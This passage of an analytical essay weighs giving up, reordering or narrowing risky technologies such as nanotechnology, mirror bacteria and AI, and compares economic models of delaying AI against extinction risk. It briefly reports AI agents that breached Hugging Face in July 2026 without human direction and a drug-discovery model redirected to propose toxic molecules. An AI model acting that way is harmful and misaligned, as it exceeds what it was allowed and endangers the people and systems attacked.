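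Joy considered building defences and rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself, and that defences against genetic engineering and robotics would take too long to build and be just as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That left relinquishment, by which he meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

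Joy's main reason for hope was America's decision to give up biological weapons. This was a poor example, since Russia had already acknowledged the secret Soviet programme by then. He was more convincing when he argued that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that people have stopped. He thought civilian and military uses could be separated reasonably well for nuclear technology but not for the new technologies, so inspectors would have to intrude on ordinary businesses on an unprecedented scale. When dangerous work can be cleanly separated from useful work, people lose fewer benefits and the authorities have to monitor less legitimate activity.

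The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. Many separate groups are making things smaller for their own reasons, so nanotechnology isn't a single project that somebody can cancel. He thought a broad ban would deny treatments to people with cancer and be "economic suicide" for those who obeyed it. It would also drive the research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on the expertise.

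Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment. Engineers could also make replicators that have to get their instructions from a secure central server, so shutting off the server would stop the copying.

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Joy never said how broad the forbidden kinds of knowledge should be, and Kurzweil wrote that any disagreement was over "granularity", meaning how finely to divide a technology before giving up part of it. But Kurzweil also argued that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, which seems to imply that fine-grained relinquishment would fail too. His position makes sense if benefits and risks are entangled across a whole field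 but separable in a particular design. This may be true of nanotechnology, but the guideline hasn't had a real test because nobody has yet built a self-replicating nanobot. He conceded that the central server wouldn't work in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions.

He didn't expect fine-grained relinquishment to be enough alone, and also wanted regulation, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance. As evidence that defences can keep up, he pointed to computer viruses, which he said did damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers. He didn't explain where this number came from. He argued that people would respond much more strongly to a lethal replicator than to a computer virus, and they probably would. But the makers of antivirus software improved it by learning from thousands of attacks that killed nobody.

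### Changing the order of inventions

A society could try to change the order in which technologies arrive instead of choosing which ones to give up. Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, and that a ban would be especially easy to evade if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. Some evasion is tolerable in a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, but not in a ban on something that could destroy the world after a single breach. But he argued that governments can affect how fast each technology develops, and that they should slow dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biology, this would mean getting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons spread.

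Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 20, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If governments delay the technology by three years and get the defence two years sooner, the gap shrinks from ten years to five and the risk falls to about 10%. Changing the timing would reduce the risk even if people eventually invent everything, as Bostrom's completion conjecture holds.

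*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a framework for governments and funders. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as code locks on nuclear weapons, change the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the harm it does without changing it. Substitutes, such as the replacements for CFCs, provide the same benefit with less danger. The paper's original version presented the approach as a principle of responsible innovation. The revised version more modestly calls it one lens among several and no substitute for broader governance.

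One of its authors, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, looks more closely at when the approach works. In *Differential Technology Development*, he gives the example of new encryption methods that can withstand quantum computers. Powerful quantum computers would break nearly all of today's encryption, and security agencies and companies are trying to replace it before anyone has such a machine. The threat is specific and widely foreseen, and the defence acts directly on it.

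Substitutes usually take longer. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, the price falls tenfold after a little over ten doublings, when the total has grown to about 1,300 times its original size. Somebody has to keep buying the substitute for years while it is still worse than what it replaces.

Sandberg also points out that it's easier to get something started than to get everyone to refrain. If fifty laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do a dangerous experiment, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 92%. This is called the unilateralist's curse. But if fifty funders each have an independent 5% chance of paying for a useful defence, the chance that at least one pays is also 92%.

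Differential development depends on knowing which technologies are dangerous, and people often don't know. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies because they have so many unpredictable effects, yet he and his co-authors call it particularly promising for AI.

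AI is a good example of the problem. Sandberg recommends making progress on safety before AI gets much more capable, but some safety research also helps to sell AI. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make them do what people want, and it helped make chatbots a commercial success. Experts have also disagreed about whether AI should come before or after other technologies. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Many people who agree with him that the order matters now want superintelligence to come late. They disagree with him about which technology is most dangerous, and his general approach provides no way to decide that.

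### Mirror life

Mirror life is probably the best current example of a danger that people can separate from the benefits. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism, which nobody has created, would be made of the opposite set.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December, warned against creating mirror bacteria. The researchers feared that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria and that little in nature would keep them in check, so they could spread and cause irreversible harm to people, animals, plants and ecosystems. Katarzyna Adamala had worked toward mirror cells, and according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the other researchers had also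 seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The warning is more credible because scientists rarely campaign against their own projects.

The scientists warning about mirror life would forbid very little. According to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, they recommend that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that mirror life wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. This is closer to a conditional moratorium than to permanent relinquishment. It also resembles the guideline Kurzweil endorsed in 2000, since it lets people study the components but not build something that reproduces.

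Research on individual mirror molecules could continue without anyone making a mirror organism. The molecules can't reproduce, and drugs made from them might work for longer because the body breaks them down slowly and tends not to mount an immune response to them. Without mirror organisms, biologists would lose a chance to learn about the basic workings of life, and industry might lose a cheap way to manufacture mirror molecules, but these losses are small compared with the danger.

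Nearly everyone may agree not to build a mirror bacterium but still disagree about the last few steps before it, where useful and dangerous research are harder to separate. For example, better methods for making large mirror molecules could help drug companies but also bring a mirror cell closer. *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a project by the research organisation RAND to identify developments that would make mirror life easier to create, whatever their purpose. It notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor. Restrictions that start too early could also hold back unrelated work on synthetic cells.

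There is still time to settle this. The scientists' own announcement, JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), put the ability to create mirror bacteria at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years.

Support for restraint has grown since the warning. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued its own warning in 2026, and that specialists met in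 Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

But a statement doesn't bind anyone who refuses to sign it. Think Global Health published a call for governments to turn the scientists' restraint into lasting policy, because it will be hard to stop a determined person from making mirror bacteria once they are feasible. The Straits Times article suggests global rules and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

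RAND's July 2026 prevention strategy, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, says governments have to act before anyone makes the first mirror organism, because containment might be impossible after that. According to the strategy, rules that adapt as people learn are unlikely to work well, since there may be few reliable warnings. With ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, governments could tighten the rules as they measured the damage. The strategy also advises the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy would be impractical and might start the race it was meant to prevent.

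The danger is uncertain, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to kz24.news, British government science advisers noted that the mirrored structure might help a bacterium avoid immune defences but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Because people can have most of the benefits without creating mirror bacteria, even a modest chance of disaster is enough reason not to create them. The uncertainty would be a better argument for going ahead if much depended on doing so.

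### AI as a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a similar separation for AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many kinds of task) and intelligence (being very good at those tasks). He would use caps on computing power, among other measures, to stop developers from building systems that have all three at or above the level of top human performance. He calls the systems he would still allow Tool AI.

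A system with only one of these properties is the easiest to manage. Aguirre's examples in the chapter *Engineering the future* are an autonomous bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, which is general, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, such as an "oracle" that knows a great deal about everything but only answers questions. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but, unlike a pet tiger, has no will of its own.

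He wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants guarantees that limit what autonomous systems can do. A guarantee would include a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe the number. Engineers already work this way in other safety-critical fields. For AI, he hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that a system has a property such as a working off-switch. Such proofs are currently possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he admits the plan is very ambitious.

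Aguirre thinks people could get almost everything they want this way. Society has barely begun to use the AI it already has, and some of the most impressive systems, including AlphaFold, are narrow. Developers can also combine several limited systems into a more capable one that people can still monitor. Better tools would make the physicists and biologists the world already has more productive. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost".

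The plan's most serious weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody connects it to other software and lets it repeatedly choose its next step. The connecting program can be short, and writing it costs far less than training the model. An oracle that is already general and highly capable can therefore be cheaply given the third property, autonomy. A company can prevent this by keeping the model on its own servers and monitoring its use, but not after it has published the weights. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers may release.

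Tool AI also does more to prevent a loss of control than to prevent misuse. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-discovery model, when redirected to find poisons, proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The model was neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre counts misuse among the risks of Tool AI that society would still have to manage.

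Aguirre also wrote in March 2025, when AI systems were much less autonomous. He judged that tools would probably be manageable if they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of that time, but they haven't. The agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 worked without human direction for long enough to organise an attack. Some tools that companies sell today may already be close to his line, so keeping to it might mean withdrawing products as well as declining to build new ones.

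### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman makes a similar promise for "humanist superintelligence", the specialised AI with limited autonomy that his company says it is building. In his November 2025 essay for Microsoft AI, he writes that it could give humanity almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. He reasons that several specialised superintelligences would be easier to align and contain than one that could do everything.

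Unlike Aguirre, he relies on what his own company chooses to build, although he also wants companies and governments to coordinate. He would allow systems to perform far beyond human level as long as each stayed within its domain. Aguirre would probably accept that for a truly narrow system.

Not all of Suleyman's examples fit the description. He imagines medical superintelligence, AI that helps produce cheap clean energy, and an AI companion for everyone. Medicine is a fairly well-defined domain. But a companion that helps people learn, work, organise their lives and feel supported would need some knowledge of almost everything, so it wouldn't be narrow even if it had little autonomy. Even the energy system would have to help with materials, batteries, supply chains and nuclear fusion. The limits on autonomy may therefore matter more to his plan than specialisation does.

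### The diagnostic system

Suleyman's best evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for diagnosing difficult medical cases. He writes that it solved 85% of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and need to order many more expensive tests.

Harsha Nori and colleagues describe the experiment in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 of the journal's cases into a kind of game. The player starts with a short description of the patient and can ask questions or order tests before committing to a diagnosis. Each test adds to a running bill. A language model provides the answers from the case report and invents plausible results for tests the report doesn't mention. Another language model checks whether the diagnosis is right.

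The human participants were 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain, with 5 to 20 years of experience. Most were generalists, and the cases were ones that a leading journal had picked because they were unusual. The doctors weren't allowed to use search engines, textbooks, AI or advice from colleagues, though in practice a doctor with such a patient would look things up or call a specialist. The 20% was also their average score, so it doesn't show the best that doctors can do, even under these conditions. And the test included no healthy patients or people with ordinary complaints, so it couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who doesn't have one.

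The claim about expensive tests applies to a different version of the system:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limiting costs | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The version that solved 80% of cases spent about a fifth less than the doctors, while the one that solved 85% spent more than twice as much as the doctors. Both results are impressive, but no single version achieved both the 85% score and the lower cost.

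The table also helps show whether the system is domain-specific. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions, not a medical model. It makes a general-purpose language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who proposes diagnoses, one who challenges them and one who watches the cost. It can run on models from several companies, and Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's o3, which can also write software and discuss philosophy. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised the score by about 29 percentage points. Adding the panel to o3 raised it by between 1 and 7 points, though it also made the cheaper version far less wasteful. Most of the diagnostic skill therefore came from progress in general AI.

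MAI-DxO is a narrow product that depends on a powerful general model. A hospital can limit what the product does, which would protect patients from some kinds of error. But somebody still has to train the general model, and other people could use that model for many other things. If medical AI keeps improving only because general models do, a society can't give up general models and keep the medical progress.

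Aguirre can draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiment. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since. If a model of o3's level is good enough to help with difficult diagnoses, hospitals could benefit from it for years without anyone building superintelligence. Developers might also use a general model to train a smaller medical one. The experiment supports Aguirre's argument that people can get a lot from general AI of limited capability better than it supports Suleyman's hope for separate superintelligences in each field.

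### Narrow and general AI in science

Many of AI's best-documented benefits in science come from narrow systems such as AlphaFold and the weather model NeuralGCM. This is good evidence that people can get large benefits without general AI. But narrow systems have had more time to produce results, and general ones have recently begun to catch up.

Mathematics gives the clearest comparison between specialised systems and language models. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level within the contest's time limits, working in ordinary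 English.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it hasn't released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to work out how many of the manuscripts are important. Even so, the model looks like much more than a tool for speeding up a mathematician's calculations.

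It's risky to generalise from mathematics, though. A computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new drug needs years of trials. A system that only wrote proofs for people to check would also have little autonomy, so Aguirre might accept it as a tool. The manuscripts are stronger evidence against narrowness than against his whole plan.

Evidence from biology is more ambiguous. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude helped with work that experts had already advanced a long way, which is roughly how Aguirre wants people to use AI. If Claude contributed the main idea, the case for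 more independent systems is stronger. In either case, the work involved a general-purpose model.

Generality probably helps in science because research problems often cross fields. Someone looking for a new drug may need to read papers, write software, interpret images and notice that a method from physics would help. Narrow tools can do many of these things, but a person has to connect them. That person keeps control of the work and also limits how fast it goes. People who expect decades of medical progress in a few years usually assume that AI will do the connecting too. If so, the benefit they hope for comes from the same combination of properties that Aguirre wants to forbid.

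### The pull toward generality

Even if narrow AI could provide most of the benefits, companies have strong reasons to build general AI. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and fifty industries split the cost equally, so each pays $20 million. A specialised medical model might cost only $100 million to train, but medicine would have to pay for all of it. The specialised model may still be cheaper to run or easier for regulators to approve, but its advantages have to be worth the extra $80 million.

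Autonomy is also profitable. Aguirre thinks companies are racing toward AGI largely because they hope to automate human labour and capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output. A tool that needs a skilled person to supervise it saves an employer less money than a system that replaces that person. The limits that make Tool AI safer therefore also make it less valuable to some buyers.

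Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and writes that overcoming this will take coordination between companies and governments. If Microsoft kept its systems narrow and its competitors didn't, Microsoft might lose customers without making the world much safer. Competition is much less of a problem for mirror life, because no company earns money from mirror bacteria, and companies can sell mirror molecules without the bacteria.

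Aguirre wants governments to change the incentives by making developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine all three properties, and protecting the makers of more limited systems from that liability. He also argues that a country that won the race to AGI would lose power to the AI, though this argument will restrain only the governments that believe it.

Some benefits would remain out of reach even if every company and government agreed to build only tools. If curing a disease twenty years sooner requires AI that is general, autonomous and better than the best scientists, dividing the technology more finely won't produce the cure that early. People would have to either wait longer for it or accept the danger of building that AI.

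## Weighing delay against catastrophe

When the same system would bring both the cure and the danger, people have to decide how long to wait for the cure in order to reduce the danger. They can roughly compare the harm of waiting with the reduction in danger by counting lives.

### A break-even sum

About 60 million people die each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the figure at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Suppose a new technology would prevent 10% of these deaths. It would save 6 million lives a year, so 30 million more people would die during a five-year delay. That is 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people alive. In expectation, the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it cut the probability of human extinction by about 0.37 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.63%.

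Other inputs give other answers:

| Share of deaths prevented | Delay | Lives lost to the delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 1 year | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 5 years | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 10% | 20 years | 120 million | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 5 years | 150 million | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 20 years | 600 million | 7.3 points |

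Delay looks easy to justify because these cuts are small compared with the risks that many AI researchers talk about, but the calculation leaves out a lot.

The break-even calculation counts lives but ignores how long they last. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a better drug might give each of them ten more years. Bostrom estimates that extinction would take roughly 40 years from the average living person. Counting years of life therefore lowers the break-even cut in extinction risk for a five-year delay from 0.37 percentage points to about 0.09. A technology that stopped ageing would raise it to about 3.7 points, because it would prevent nearly all deaths and everyone who died waiting would lose as many years as the survivors stood to gain.

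The sum also leaves out people who don't exist yet. If 82 billion people would live in the future and each counts as much as a person alive now, the break-even cut in extinction risk falls to about 0.03 percentage points. The sum leaves out disasters short of extinction too. If a catastrophe would kill one person in ten, a delay would have to lower its chance by 3.7 percentage points to break even.

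Most importantly, the calculation doesn't show whether waiting lowers the risk at all. Suppose the risk is 10% and safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. Five years of research lowers the risk by 0.49 percentage points, which is just enough to justify the delay. If the risk starts at 1%, the same research lowers it by only 0.05 points, and the delay leads to more deaths than it prevents. The delay may not save anyone if it just lets a more careless developer catch up.

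### How much risk is wealth worth?

Economists have built models of the same trade-off that include income as well as lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times as high, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should keep using the AI as long as

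δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so v(c) is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ.

How fast v(c) rises depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before. At γ = 2 or more, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone. With growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

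| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ in the table, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% growth. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much the answer changes when the inputs change by amounts nobody can rule out.

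Jones's other model has a single risk at the start and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Suppose γ = 2 and well-being today is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, they should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, or 14%, in exchange for infinite consumption. But consumption would grow by 2% a year even if they took no risk, which would provide part of the same gain, so the limit falls to 7.1%.

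Longer lives change this a great deal:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespan doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra wealth is worth less the more people already have, but in this model a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, and most of the medical benefits are still forecasts.

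Jones finds that giving more weight to the future makes society more cautious if AI only brings wealth, as one would expect, but raises the acceptable risk above 90% if AI also doubles lifespans. Much of this increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In Jones's example with a fixed number of births, the limit is 50%. Both versions assume that lifespans never improve without AI. If people who turned down AI would get the same medicine a century later by other means, they would be giving up much less.

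Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include it. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the results then favored pausing in some cases where they hadn't before. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much consumption a society should give up to avoid the risk entirely. In their model, a patient society that expects fast growth from AI should give up a substantial share even when the long-run risk looks almost negligible.

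### Can faster growth be safer?

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, so a world without AI also risks extinction, which the comparison so far has left out. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend properly on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop the argument and conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

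Goff (2025) explains the distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, continues for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and ends once the technology is established.

With state risks alone, it helps to move quickly. If h(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A, and technology advances at speed s, the total hazard on the way to safety is

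∫ h(A)/s dA

and the chance of surviving is e to the minus that total. Suppose the way to safety takes 200 years at the present speed, with a hazard of 0.2% a year. The total is 0.4, and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. At twice the speed, it spends half as long at every level and has an 82% chance. The hazard in a given year may be higher along the way, but there are fewer such years.

Growth also makes people richer, and richer people value life more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Jones's society stops using AI for the same reason. This rising demand for safety can produce what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, where risk first rises with wealth and then falls, and faster growth makes the fall come sooner.

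If each invention carries a fixed transition risk however quickly it arrives, speed doesn't change the total transition risk. But hurried experiments may be more dangerous than slow ones. According to a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the paper, faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case there may be a best speed, which is above zero as long as any state risk exists.

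A toy model shows how much the best speed depends on the risk from experimenting. Let the yearly hazard be a + b·s², where a is the state risk, b·s² is the risk from experimenting, and s is speed, with the present speed set to 1. If the journey takes 100/s years, the total hazard is 100 × (a/s + b·s), which is lowest when s = √(a/b). With a = 0.2% and b = 0.05%, the best speed is twice the present one. With b = 0.8%, it's half the present one. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone who wants to accelerate and someone who wants to slow down could agree on the equation and the value of a, and disagree only about b.

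The result is also less relevant to a pause in AI than it may seem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology together, so their main result isn't an argument against slowing the most advanced AI while speeding up vaccines. They also measure the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. Any constant hazard eventually makes disaster certain, so stagnation always does badly on this measure, though it may be safer over a shorter period. A world that stopped at a hazard of 0.01% a year would have about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years, which is better than a 20% chance during a rapid advance to safety. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes a similar point, that speeding through looks less attractive if the risk still has far to rise before it peaks.

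Wealth also does not necessarily make governments careful. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that states, however rich, build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. The United States and the Soviet Union both got much richer while building tens of thousands of warheads.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper asks when to launch superintelligence if the only people who matter are those alive today. He compares it to surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

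(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the risk starts at p₀, and it falls continuously at a rate r. The best time to launch is

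t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this comes out negative. His results for a few cases are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
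| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short both when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it's very fast, because the work is soon done.

Bostrom's model sets the death rate, m₀, at 1/40 a year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan if the rate never changes. But it also implies about 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting, more than three times the real number, which is lower because most people alive today aren't old yet. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, putting the actual death rate of about 0.76% into his formula lengthens the optimal wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be a little shorter, since today's population would age during the wait. Using the actual rate also lowers the risk above which waiting makes sense from about 19% to about 6%, so launching at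 once would still be better at a 5% risk.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people discount the future by 3% a year. With a 50% risk that research can't reduce, this changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again. He also assumes that people value each additional year somewhat less, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. But he assumes this effect is fairly weak. Under his central estimate, without discounting, launching now would still be better than never launching at a risk of up to about 93%.

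In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system and can test it. In one scenario, where that system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, Bostrom recommends pausing for about nine months before releasing it. If people could also choose when to finish the system, he would recommend finishing it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on this late speedup in safety research, and he chose the rates of progress himself. If a finished superintelligence turned out to be hard to study safely, rushing to build it would give up five years of research without the faster progress that was supposed to replace it.

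Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He says a pause could backfire, for example if work moves to less careful countries or into the military, if progress in chips and algorithms leads to a sudden jump when the pause ends, or if a temporary halt becomes permanent. He thinks these problems are least likely if a leading developer pauses by using up part of its lead.

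Critics mostly object to what Bostrom measures. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, pointed out that living people want more than long and healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people care about their ageing parents too, which favours moving sooner, and that he was studying one part of ethics without endorsing it as the whole. That describes his method fairly, but the wish for humanity to continue has no equivalent in favour of speed, and he left it for later work. His 97% is therefore the answer to a narrower question than whether living people should want to take the risk.

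### The charge that delay kills

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, put the moral argument for speed bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowdown in AI will cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

The factual part of Andreessen's murder charge is plausible, because if AI will cure diseases, some people will die if the cure comes later. But people would also die if AI came too soon, and Andreessen leaves them out. A regulator who delays a drug to test it isn't a murderer, even if patients die during the trial and the drug turns out to work. Whether the delay was wrong depends on what the regulator could reasonably have expected to learn.

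One reply to Andreessen is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a society that delays a technology for a year can still launch it afterwards. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, calls loss of control a mistake people can make only once. He doubts that an indefinite pause is desirable or feasible, but thinks just one extra year at the right moment could reduce the risk significantly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), whom Jones cites, show more generally that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if some of its harms are hard to reverse.

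Waiting can also do irreversible harm. People may die whom the technology could have saved, and a moratorium may be hard to lift. Irreversibility is a reason to wait when people expect to learn something that might change their decision and will be able to resume. It is a much weaker reason for a pause with no research programme and no conditions for ending it.

Another reply is that Andreessen counts the people a delay would kill, but not the future people who would never live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. One commenter on his new paper asks what would have happened if earlier generations had gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If ten generations had each accepted a 50% risk of extinction, the chance of anyone being here now would be about 0.1%.

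Some philosophers don't think that failing to create happy people harms anyone, and on that view the loss is much smaller. Another commenter argued that most people act as if they care mainly about the living, and cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the most straightforward way, didn't judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Evidence about what people think doesn't settle what they ought to think, and people who care more about the living can still care a good deal about everyone else.

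The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers may refuse, and the driver has no right to decide for them. In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom, he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

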